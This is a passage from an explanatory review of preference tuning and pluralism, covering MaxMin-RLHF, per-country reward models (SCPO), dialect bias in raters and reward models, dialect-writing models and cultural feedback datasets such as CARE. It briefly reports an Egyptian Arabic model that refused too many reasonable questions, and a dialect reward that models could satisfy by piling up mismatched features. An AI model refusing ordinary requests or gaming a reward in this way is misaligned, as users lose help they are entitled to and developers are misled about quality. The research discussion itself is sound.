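The proposed remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts raters into groups without using any information about their backgrounds. It trains several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats the assignment and retraining. Simulated raters were all in the right groups after four rounds of this. The method then tunes the language model in steps, each time raising the reward of the group that is currently worst off.

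GPT-4 also judged the results by comparing the tuned models' answers to 50 prompts with the starting model's. Across three pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 56–60% of comparisons by the minority's standards, while models tuned with a single reward model on ten-to-one data won 45–46%. MaxMin-RLHF also did slightly better by the majority's standards. Fifty prompts are too few to be confident about any one of these differences, but MaxMin-RLHF did better by the minority's standards in all three pairs.

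The method works best when one answer can satisfy everybody. In a smaller test, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the tuned model learned to write short, positive reviews. When two groups want incompatible things, protecting the worst-off group means satisfying fewer users overall. If each group gets a reward of 1 for its preferred answer and 0 for the other, the fairest mixture in the 70/30 example gives A and B half the time each, which pleases 50% of users on average, compared with 70% for always giving A. The mixture would be the same if only 1% preferred B, even if they were trolls or had misread the instructions.

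The method also needs a common scale to decide which group is worst off, and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't provide one. Adding ten to every reward in one group's model would leave its predictions unchanged but make the group look better off. Developers must also choose the number of groups in advance, and real raters may not divide neatly into groups.

### A reward model for each country

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes SCPO, a method that uses real people's judgements to make a separate reward model for each country. The researchers took scores from PRISM's raters in seven countries and left out Britain and the United States, which they treated as representing majority opinion. They started from OpenAssistant's general reward model, which they also used as a stand-in for mainstream preferences.

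SCPO first filters each country's comparisons, keeping only those where the general model puts the rater's preferred answer below a threshold probability of winning. A threshold of 50% keeps only the comparisons where the rater disagreed with the general model, about 41% of the total. The best results came from a threshold of 70%, which also keeps cases of mild agreement.

SCPO then gives each remaining comparison a weight in training:

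weight = min(exp((r₊ − r₋)/β), 1)

r₊ is the general model's reward for the answer that the rater preferred, and r₋ is its reward for the rejected one. Here β controls how quickly the weight falls, and has nothing to do with drift. If the general model agrees with the rater, the weight is 1. With β = 1, the weight is 0.37 if the general model favours the rejected answer by one point, and 0.05 if it does so by three. SCPO therefore looks for comparisons in which a country differs from the mainstream, then plays down those in which it differs most.

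The table shows how often each reward model predicted the choices of raters who were not in its training data. Plain tuning weights all of a country's comparisons equally. The SCPO results use the tuned settings.

| Country | All pairs: untuned | All pairs: plain tuning | All pairs: SCPO | Disagreeing pairs: plain tuning | Disagreeing pairs: filter only | Disagreeing pairs: SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
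| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% | 25.6% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 61.7% | 27.4% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% | 30.3% | 58.7% | 28.8% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 24.5% | 59.2% | 22.7% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 34.5% | 70.6% | 40.7% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 22.5% | 73.7% | 25.4% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% | 28.5% | 59.2% | 27.7% |
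| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% | 27.4% | 63.0% | 28.7% |

SCPO improved on plain tuning by 1.3 percentage points on average, with gains in five of the seven countries. Which comparisons were kept seems to have mattered. In a test where Oh and colleagues kept the same number at random and weighted them the same way, average accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 63.7% for the filter.

The advantage is still fragile. A country needed only a little over 20 raters to be included, and the researchers set aside 15% of raters for testing, so some countries' results may rest on three or four people. The tuned settings also match the ones that did best in tests on the same kind of data, which could have inflated the scores. With a larger general model, Tülu 3, tuned SCPO averaged 61.8%, compared with 62.9% for plain tuning and 62.6% for no tuning. Weighting without the filter did best there, at 63.0%.

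Oh and colleagues also compared the reward models' scores with national survey answers in four countries. SCPO scored 89.7% for similarity, compared with 83.0% for the general model. But the researchers chose countries where SCPO had already done well, and in Australia it did slightly worse than the general model.

### Does damping remove mistakes or minority views?

On pairs where a country's raters disagreed with the general model, tuned SCPO matched the raters' choice only 28.7% of the time. A reward model built for Chile or Israel would still usually predict the mainstream preference when local people did not share it. Filtering without weighting matched the raters on 63.0% of these pairs, but its accuracy on all pairs fell to 46.9%, worse than guessing.

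Oh and colleagues treat the higher score as a possible sign of bias. They reason that a small disagreement may reflect a subtle cultural difference, while a large one contradicts a strong consensus and is more likely to be a rater's mistake. This reasoning holds only if the general model scores answers for that country accurately. If it learned little about a culture, a real cultural difference could look like a large mistake.

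Their examples include several kinds of disagreement. One of the most divergent answers is a reply about slicing a cheesecake that breaks off into computer code, which few people would want a model to imitate. Another describes New Zealand's National Party as being for white, middle-aged people, a political opinion that some raters may have wanted to hear. A South African rater who asked whether rich people control the government preferred a reply that called the topic complex to one that gave an opinion. SCPO gives that choice a weight of 0.25, although it could easily reflect a considered view of how AI should discuss politics.

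The general model is sometimes wrong. A Canadian rater asked how to start learning Japanese and whether they were too old. They preferred a reply about learning Japanese to one that began "I am 58", as if the chatbot were the person asking. The general model scored the second reply 6.25 points higher. At β = 1, that gap reduces the weight of the rater's sensible vote to 0.002, so SCPO almost removes it.

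The accuracy figures can't show how common each kind is. Filtering alone may look good on pairs where raters and the general model disagreed because the reward model has learned to reverse the general model's choices. A model that always did this would score 100% on those pairs without using any information about the country. The published averages imply that the reward model trained with filtering alone was right on only about 36% of the pairs where raters and the general model agreed, compared with about 88% for tuned SCPO.

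The best evidence that some disagreements are worth learning from comes from Mexico. With the original settings, which kept only disagreements, SCPO raised accuracy there from 60.9% to 67.7% on all pairs and from 34.5% to 54.8% on disagreeing ones. The untuned general model did little better than chance in Mexico, so disagreeing with it was weak evidence of a mistake.

A more direct test would be to show the same answers to several people from one country. If independent raters repeatedly chose the same answer against the general model, their choices would be unlikely to be random errors. Researchers could try this with the repeated judgements in Community Alignment, but not with PRISM, because most of its conversations were unique to one rater. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from English text and may not apply to Spanish in Chile and Mexico or Hebrew in Israel. They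 also acknowledge that treating a country as one culture can hide minorities within it.

### Do demographic labels predict what a person will choose?

People who train a separate reward model for each country assume that where someone lives helps predict what they want. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption in *Beyond Demographics*. They gathered 147,297 ratings from about 2,600 people in the United States, who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive various texts were. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings either from the text alone or from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education.

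These labels slightly improved the model's predictions for raters it had seen in training, but added almost nothing for new raters. For the raters it had seen, an anonymous ID number helped much more, because it let the model learn each person's habits. The labels helped mainly with people who had a unique combination of them, which the model could use like an ID number. The model had therefore learned very little about how groups rated texts.

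Demographic labels can be more useful for predicting averages than individual judgements. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied three datasets in which several people judged whether the same text was offensive. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of a text. Overall agreement was 63–71%, and it differed by at most 3.1 percentage points between pairs of people from the same group and pairs from different groups.

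Wang and colleagues gave language models the raters' demographic profiles and asked them to predict the raters' judgements. The profiles made little difference to accuracy on individual judgements, which stayed at about 59% for models without extra training. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text across all its raters, the profiles cut the squared error from 0.191 to 0.132. The error fell to 0.128 when the models also reasoned about how the text might affect someone with that profile. Averaging evens out personal quirks but preserves shared tendencies, which makes small group effects easier to see.

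A model can predict the overall average correctly and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one of which chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong about both, but still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%.

These studies mainly concern attitudes. Labels may be better at predicting how people use language, because speakers of a dialect share its grammar and much of its vocabulary even when they disagree about what is offensive. Neither study tested whether a label for someone's dialect predicts which wording they find natural.

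Developers could instead give a reward model information about the individual user. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EVALUESTEER* with invented users. They took the users' values from real survey responses and assigned their preferred styles. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and no crowd workers compared them. When given a user's full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, the best reward models picked the right answer less than 75% of the time. When given only the relevant statements, they were right more than 99% of the time. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just those statements. When a user's values favored one answer and their preferred style favored another, the models tended to pick the one that matched the style.

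## Does preference tuning help or harm speakers of dialects?

People who write to a chatbot in a dialect need it to understand them, treat them with respect and, if they wish, reply in the same dialect. Preference tuning could help if raters know the dialect and reward answers that meet these needs. It could also do harm, because raters who don't know the dialect may mistake its grammar for errors or its idioms for insults. Researchers have looked for both effects in raters, reward models and finished chatbots, mostly in English.

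### When raters mistake dialect for abuse

Some of the best evidence about raters comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for hate speech and abuse. A program estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. The higher the estimate, the more likely workers were to have labelled the tweet offensive in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the second (0.35).

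Some of those tweets may have been offensive, so the correlations alone don't prove that the workers were wrong. But the workers could easily have misread others. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". A widely used toxicity detector, trained on crowdworkers' labels, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

Models trained on the tweets also exaggerated the pattern in the labels. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the first collection and tested it on tweets that the workers had not called offensive. It wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English, compared with 9% of those in the English typical of white Americans.

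The researchers then ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the researchers encouraged a third group to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered yes for tweets in African American English.

| Information given to raters | "Could offend someone" | "Offends me" |
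|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions from the first row were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. One extra piece of information therefore changed many votes, and it would be easy to add to a feedback project. It is less clear whether the new votes were more accurate. About 75% of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The study had no separate judgments from speakers of African American English to compare with the raters' votes.

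Raters' labels depend on their attitudes as well as their knowledge. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Both studies concern labels for tweets, but raters make a similar judgement when they decide which of two chatbot answers is more harmful.

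### What native speakers thought of ChatGPT

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, collected informal letters, social media posts and text messages in standard American and British English and eight other varieties: African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. They sent these to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and asked people to judge the replies to messages in their own variety of English.

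Two of the researchers first counted ten distinctive features of each variety in about 50 messages and in GPT-3.5's replies. The replies to standard American English contained 78% as many of its features as the messages did, and the replies to standard British English 72%. The figure was 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan and between 2% and 4% for the other five varieties. Most of the British features that survived are also standard in American English, so the 72% overstates how much distinctly British usage GPT-3.5 kept. The share of texts with British spelling was about 40 percentage points lower in the replies than in the British messages.

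Because a reply in standard English can still be a good one, the second part of the study asked at least 11 native speakers of each variety, recruited through Prolific, to rate replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, speakers rated GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending. They also rated the model's comprehension of the messages 9% lower. However, they rated the replies as 10% more respectful, and they rated replies to African American English as no more stereotyping than those to the standard varieties.

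Telling the models to match the style of the message did not solve the problem. GPT-3.5's replies became 9% more stereotyping across all ten varieties, and raters thought it understood the messages 6% less well. GPT-4's imitations scored 10% higher than GPT-3.5's for comprehension and 6% higher for warmth, but they were 18% more stereotyping. One Singaporean called an exaggerated attempt at Singlish "slightly cringeworthy", but some speakers were pleased, including a Jamaican who was impressed that ChatGPT could understand so much patois.

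Some of the gap between varieties may come from the design of the study. The standard messages were Reddit posts, while those in five of the other varieties were personal letters. Each group rated only replies to its own variety, so the groups may also have used the scales differently. Prolific's participants are concentrated in Europe and North America, so its Kenyans and Singaporeans are an unusual sample. Both models had been preference-tuned, but the study didn't compare them with versions from before that tuning, so the ratings don't show whether it helped or hurt.

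### Seventeen reward models

Researchers can test a reward model directly by giving it the same text in two varieties of a language. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rejected Dialects* with 17 models that had performed well on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. People judged which answer was better for some prompts, while for others a strong language model's answer was assumed to be better than a weak one's.

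RewardBench is almost entirely in mainstream American English. The researchers removed the programming questions, leaving 1,843 prompts, and converted the text into African American English with two sets of ten rules. The first set changes grammar. Three speakers of African American English had checked its rules on sample sentences and found each at least 91.4% accurate. The second set changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. Linguistics students who speak the dialect had rated text produced by those rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

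All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in the converted text. Their average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For the original prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a number. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer "1234" above the refusal. A chatbot tuned with such a reward model could become less safe for people who write in the dialect.

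This test assumes that the better answer in mainstream English is still better after conversion. That is reasonable for the PIN, but nobody who speaks African American English compared the converted answers, and the conversion rules could have made some good answers harder to read.

### Why human-written text gave a different result

Mire and colleagues also asked whether reward models score text lower just because it is in African American English. They used the converted answers from RewardBench and a second dataset of 2,365 pairs written by people. Most of these pairs consisted of a tweet in African American English and a person's translation into mainstream English. They measured the gap in scores with Cohen's *d*, which gives an average difference in standard deviations.

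| | Rule-converted answers | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models that favoured mainstream English | 17 | 6 |
| Reward models that favoured African American English | 0 | 9 |
| No significant preference | 0 | 2 |
| Range of *d* (positive favours mainstream English) | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

If the dialect alone lowered the scores from all 17 reward models, it should have done so in both datasets. One likely explanation for the difference is that the low scores were partly due to unnatural text, since reward models probably penalise awkward English of any kind. A speaker doesn't use every feature of her dialect at every opportunity, but a program may apply a rule wherever it fits.

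The direction of translation could also matter. The original text was in mainstream English in the first dataset and mostly in African American English in the second. In both, the original scored higher more often than the rewritten version. A reward model that favoured spontaneous writing over paraphrase would produce this pattern even if it had no preference between dialects.

The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test. They are mainly tweets, which look very different from chatbot answers, and the researchers had to score them without a prompt, so reward models may behave unpredictably with them. Mire and colleagues also found that, in this dataset, nine of the 17 reward models gave lower scores to texts that used more vocabulary typical of African American English. That analysis compared texts with different meanings, so it can't separate dialect from subject matter. A better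 test would use pairs of chatbot answers written from scratch by people who speak both varieties.

When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 reward models still scored an answer in mainstream English above the same answer converted to African American English, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. The user's dialect made some difference, since for 13 of the models the gap was slightly smaller than when the prompt was in mainstream English. The converted answers were just as unnatural in this test, so the same uncertainty applies to this finding.

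If such a bias exists in natural text, even a small one could matter. Suppose a reward model scores the dialect version of an answer 0.2 points below the mainstream version. Tuning then multiplies the odds of producing the dialect version rather than the mainstream one by exp(−0.2/β), where β is again the drift penalty. At β = 1 the odds fall by 18%, but at β = 0.1 they fall by 86%.

### Reward models that change with the topic

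In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten newer reward models on reasoning problems that people had translated into African American English. Each problem had one correct answer, which stayed the same in both versions. Yang measured how much a reward model's score for that answer changed with the dialect of the question.

Eight of the ten reward models had a significant overall preference for one dialect, but the direction depended on the topic. Pooled across the models, answers to questions about algorithms scored 0.43 points higher when the question was in mainstream English. Answers about logic and planning scored 0.08 and 0.14 points higher when the question was in African American English. The difference for mathematics was not significant. All the effects were small (*d* ≤ 0.25). The direction also depended on the training stage. One 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama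 favoured mainstream English by 0.41 points, while a version built on the instruction-tuned Llama favoured African American English by 0.19.

These results make it less likely that the reward models uniformly penalize African American English, but they do not show how tuning with those models would change a chatbot. Preference tuning depends only on the gap between the scores of answers to the same prompt, and Yang scored one answer to each question. A reward model could give lower scores to all answers to dialect questions and still rank the answers to each question correctly. It could also give them similar average scores to answers to other questions and rank them badly.

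Yang also scored single words as replies to a question about the greatest thing ever. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than words found only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Because these words differ in meaning, the comparison is weak evidence about dialect, but it does suggest that reward models don't penalise dialect based on individual words alone.

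### Gaps that start before feedback

Other parts of Yang's study suggest why feedback alone is unlikely to give dialect speakers equal service. A language model's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, produced an average of 0.07 more tokens per word for African American English than for mainstream English. The tokeniser cannot be the whole explanation, because when Yang made nine models read text one character at a time, the accuracy gap between the dialects grew for five and shrank for four.

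Nine models that had only been pretrained also predicted African American English less accurately. Their average loss was about 0.56 higher per token, which means they gave each token a little over half the probability they gave tokens in the mainstream version. These differences multiply over a sentence, so at that rate a 20-token sentence in African American English would be *e*^(20 × 0.56), or about 70,000, times less likely than its mainstream equivalent. This is only a rough guide to chatbot answers, because the texts were reasoning problems.

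Tuning would have to overcome that difference to make the two versions equally likely. Under the formula for the best possible tuned model, this requires a reward advantage of β × 20 × 0.56.

| β | Reward advantage needed | Share of raters who would have to prefer the dialect version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 99.999% |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 75% |

At β = 0.1, a clear majority would be enough, but raters would almost never see an answer that is 70,000 times less likely than its standard equivalent.

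Yang also compared how different texts would change a model's parameters during pretraining. On a scale where 1 means identical changes, two unrelated texts in mainstream English scored 0.57 on average. The same text in mainstream and African American English scored 0.35, about the same as a text paired with a copy missing 15% of its characters. A model may therefore learn less about a dialect from mainstream text than the shared meaning of the two versions would suggest.

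On the reasoning problems, answers were 3.09 percentage points less accurate for questions in African American English. Adding spelling noise or translating the questions into another language lowered accuracy by at most 1.23 points. Yang argues that fixing only one stage would leave much of the problem in place. Yang found differences at every stage but did not train any models, so the study does not show how much each stage contributes to the final gap. Mire and colleagues add that better tuning data might hide racial biases learned in pretraining without removing them.

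### Teaching a model to write in dialect

A chatbot can understand a dialect without being able to write in it. A speaker of Indian English might ask a company to "prepone" (bring forward) a delivery. Current models usually understand the request but reply in standard American English. That may be enough for a user who only wants the parcel sooner, but it is no use to someone who wants help writing a message to her grandmother or dialogue for a play in Indian English.

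In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tried to teach three small open models to write in Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They first continued the models' pretraining on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, because they thought later tuning could not bring out a dialect the model had never learned. They then trained the models to imitate answers in a target variety, and finally applied preference tuning.

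Painter and colleagues built their training data without having dialect speakers compare answers. They took the preferred answers from a public dataset built from AI feedback and used a rule-based program to convert them into each variety, producing between 11,800 and 18,400 pairs per variety. In every pair, they treated the converted answer as better than the original. DPO on these pairs teaches a model to use more of the features in the rules, whether or not a speaker would use them in a given sentence.

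The researchers compared DPO with two forms of reinforcement learning, GRPO and GSPO, which used a reward calculated by a program. Most of this reward came from a classifier that estimated the probability that each of the target variety's features was present:

dialect score = log(1 + *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)

Australian English had 20 features, Northern British 30 and Indian 38. If the classifier is certain that an answer contains three features, the score is log 4, or 1.39. Three more raise it to log 7, or 1.95. Each extra feature adds less than the last, but none lowers the score, so the model can raise its score by combining features that don't belong together. Two other terms, with a combined weight of 20%, rewarded answers for keeping the meaning of a reference answer.

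This tuning had little effect on benchmarks, most of which tested understanding. The researchers ran five tests on each of the three models in each of the three varieties, for 45 scores. GRPO never changed a score by more than 1.6 percentage points compared with fine-tuning on dialect answers alone. DPO had larger effects in a few cases. It raised the Northern British version of Llama from 51% to 59% at identifying dialects, but lowered the Australian version of Qwen from 56% to 50% on a set of language tasks in African American English.

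The models' writing changed more. After tuning for Northern British English, one wrote about decisions that "align with me core values". An Indian English version began a reply with "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". The extra pretraining alone produced hardly any of these dialect features. Most appeared after fine-tuning on the converted answers, and preference tuning mainly changed which ones the models used.

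### More dialect features, less convincing dialect

To test whether the writing was recognisable, Painter and colleagues recruited six people, two native or near-native speakers of each variety. They compared replies that versions of Llama had given to 25 casual questions, without knowing which version had written each. They were asked which reply sounded more dialectal, not which was better or more pleasant to read. The table shows the first version's share of the votes, excluding ties.

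| Comparison | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on dialect answers, against an ordinary tuned model | 48% | 84% | 87% |
| GRPO aimed at one variety, against GRPO with no target variety | 34% | 71% | 85% |
| GRPO aimed at one variety, against dialect fine-tuning alone | 46% | 55% | 38% |

Fine-tuning on converted answers clearly made the Indian and Northern British models sound more dialectal, but rewarding them for still more features did not. GRPO scored highest on the feature classifier, but judges choosing among the three tuning methods picked DPO most often for Indian English (50% of votes) and Northern British English (52%). For Australian English, they picked GSPO most often, with 36%, barely more than the third expected by chance. In a separate analysis of the text, GRPO produced the fewest recognisable dialect markers for Llama and Qwen.

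Painter and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the source of the features, a research database called eWAVE. Linguists compiled it to record which grammatical features occur in which varieties of English. It doesn't show which features make speech sound typically Australian or Indian, and many occur in several varieties. A model can therefore satisfy the classifier with forms that local people don't associate with their region.

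These results come from very few people. Each figure in the table summarises at most 50 judgements, and in the last row between 18 and 28 of the 50 were ties. The two Australian judges agreed barely more than chance would predict, so the Australian results are especially uncertain. The replies with and without a target variety also came from models trained on different data, which could explain some of the difference.

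Microsoft's Phi-4, acting as an AI judge, chose the replies aimed at one variety over the untargeted ones every time in all three varieties. The Australian human judges did so only 34% of the time. A developer who relied on Phi-4 might have concluded that the Australian model was a complete success.

### How speakers want an assistant to sound

Speakers of a dialect might not want a chatbot to imitate it, even perfectly. In *DialectLLM*, a separate project despite its similar name, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked linguists and native speakers to rate how common each eWAVE feature was in their variety and to say whether an AI model should use it. Depending on the variety, they rejected up to 90% of the features for models. All of them recognised the filler word "like", as in "He was, like, very angry", but none wanted an assistant to use it.

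The researchers used language models and these ratings to write two versions of each reply. The user version could include any feature that people use, while the assistant version included only features that the reviewers considered suitable for AI. Both used local vocabulary and spelling. New participants, all native speakers of one of six varieties, then compared 100 pairs of replies for their variety and chose the reply in each pair that better represented how a model should respond.

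| Variety | Preferred assistant version | No preference | Preferred user version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Nigerian | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Philippine | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Australian | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Scottish | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Indian | 53% | 41% | 6% |

Very few people preferred the user version, but the strength of their preference varied by dialect. Speakers of Irish and Nigerian English strongly preferred the assistant version in 68% of pairs, compared with 15% for Indian English and 9% for Scottish English. In their comments, speakers criticised the user version for fillers, informal pronouns such as "youse" and exaggerated grammar.

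Those criticisms may partly reflect poor imitation. One user version for Australian English called roadside restaurants "your most best bet for, like, authentic, home-cooked meals". Someone could reject that sentence without rejecting natural Australian English. The assistant version was also odd in places. It began with "That there sounds like an exciting adventure".

The instructions could also have influenced the result. The guidelines for rating Nigerian English features included the advice that it was important for models to respond grammatically. When speakers compared DialectLLM with an earlier system, the researchers told them that a model generally should not use nonstandard constructions. The comparison of the user and assistant versions by Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues followed a similar procedure, so the speakers may have had the same advice in mind.

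The comparison also did not include a reply in standard American English, so the results show that speakers preferred lightly marked dialect to heavily marked dialect, but not whether they preferred either to standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Fleisig and colleagues likewise heard from a speaker of African American English who was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing it. Painter and colleagues think speakers should have the option of a reply in their own variety, even if many never use it.

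A rater who speaks a dialect may sincerely prefer that an assistant write in standard English. Developers who want the model to write in dialect on request need to collect comparisons for those requests separately. Otherwise, votes about how an assistant should sound could teach the model to avoid the dialect in stories and personal messages too.

The researchers also used their replies to test and train models. Even leading models of 2025 chose the reply that suited a user's dialect only about 70% of the time. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B to choose replies raised its accuracy from roughly 30% to 90% for conversations with one exchange, and improved its ability to identify dialects by 16 to 20 percentage points. But training a model to identify dialects made it about 11 points worse at choosing suitable replies, so recognising a dialect and responding appropriately to it seem to be partly separate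 skills. Choosing a reply is still easier than writing one, and the researchers' rules, not individual speakers' votes, determined which choices were correct.

### Little feedback from dialect speakers in other languages

Few projects outside English seem to have dialect speakers compare answers to tune a model. Arabic would be an obvious language for such projects, because people across the Arab world use Modern Standard Arabic for formal writing and broadcasting but speak regional varieties that differ greatly in grammar and vocabulary.

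The largest recent dataset of Arab preferences does not cover those varieties. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) introduces more than 31,000 training pairs about behaviour in 22 countries, but only in English and Modern Standard Arabic. A language model wrote the preferred and rejected answers from descriptions of local customs, and native speakers checked the test data. The dataset can show that a custom differs between Morocco and Oman, but not how a Moroccan would naturally talk about it.

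Nile-Chat, a family of models for Egyptian Arabic, came closer to using dialect feedback. In *Nile-Chat*, Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Google's Gemma 3 on more than a billion words of Egyptian Arabic, including transcripts of 854,000 audio and video recordings. About a quarter of the training data was in the Latin script, which Egyptians often use online. Evaluators of an early version found that it refused too many reasonable questions, switched to English too often and ignored instructions about length and style.

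The researchers used these complaints to decide what to fix, but did not ask people to compare answers for the final tuning. To reduce the switching between languages, for example, they had Claude rewrite the affected answers. The tuning therefore used Claude's output as the standard for natural Egyptian Arabic. This approach is cheap, and people still found the faults, but the tuned model could learn any mistakes Claude makes in the dialect.

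Two other Arabic projects used preference data on a larger scale. *Jais 2* (2026) describes more than 200,000 pairs that began with public preference collections. *Fanar* (2025) describes about 250,000 in Arabic and English, with an AI model choosing many of the preferred answers and people judging the most delicate cultural questions. Fanar's developers found that their model sometimes replied in the wrong language. They traced this to an imbalance between Arabic and English in the preference data, which had trained the model to default to the more common language. The same could happen to a dialect that makes up only a small part of a feedback dataset.

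In other projects, dialect speakers have mainly evaluated models. Native speakers rated the output of *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025) after training. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) collected ratings of Egyptian, Moroccan, Levantine and Gulf Arabic to check an AI judge's assessments. Neither project used the ratings to tune its models.

Work on German dialects is at an earlier stage. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) measured prejudice in existing models without collecting feedback to correct it. For *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), researchers tested several models themselves before choosing one to write Bavarian. They concluded from GPT-4o-mini's sentences that the model must have seen the dialect in training, but called the output of Google's Gemma 2 "pseudo-Bavarian".

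## Does feedback from native speakers improve a model's grasp of their culture?

There is much better evidence that native speakers' feedback improves a model's knowledge of their culture's facts and manners than that it brings the opinions the model expresses closer to theirs. A model can get the facts and manners right without expressing the culture's opinions. For example, it might advise a couple visiting Egypt not to hold hands in the street, but give a liberal Westerner's answer when asked for an opinion on the custom. A model could also match Egyptians' average answers to a survey of values but give the wrong advice on how to greet a host in Cairo.

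A model that does well on one test of cultural understanding may not do well on another. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) describes models tuned on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese data. The features of the data that went with higher scores differed across models, languages, and tests of knowledge, values and norms.

### Nine raters and three cultures

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far. Its dataset, also called CARE, contains 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, with about 31,700 answers that native speakers rated. Nearly two thirds of the questions are about Chinese, Arab or Japanese culture, and the rest are about other countries. Many came from existing collections such as Aya, the volunteer project in 65 languages. Those collections had little about manners or everyday life, so native speakers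 wrote about 650 more questions, drawing on social media posts about culture shock.

Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters did most of the judging. For each question, they ranked answers from nine models and scored each one from 1 to 10 for how well it suited the culture. Nine other native speakers each rated answers to 75 of the questions and agreed closely with the original raters. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese. Agreement was probably this high partly because Guo and colleagues left out highly controversial topics.

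The researchers paired the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers to each question to make one comparison. They used DPO to tune four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, separately for each language. For testing, they held out 150 questions about each culture. GPT-4o scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 against human reference answers, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' scores.

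| Model | Chinese questions | Arab questions | Japanese questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every score rose, but nine of the twelve gains were smaller than half a point. The next table shows the average gain for each of CARE's five categories and how many questions native speakers in the three cultures could answer without looking anything up.

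| Category | Typical subject | Native speakers knew the answer | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Whether a cinema ticket gives the time of the film or the trailers | 90–100% | 0.58 |
| Opinion | Whether Chinese people like stinky tofu | 53–90% | 0.51 |
| Social norms | Whether to call an older person by their first name | 87–100% | 0.38 |
| Entities | Things specific to the culture, such as its foods | 17–70% | 0.29 |
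| Literacy | Proverbs, slang and other points of language | 20–56% | 0.17 |

Tuning helped least with literacy and entities, the categories where native speakers were least sure of the answers. These averages are rough because each category has only 30 test questions per culture. Even the opinion questions test knowledge. For example, the reference answer about stinky tofu is that some Chinese people like it and many do not, so a model can do well without taking a side.

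### Where the gains came from

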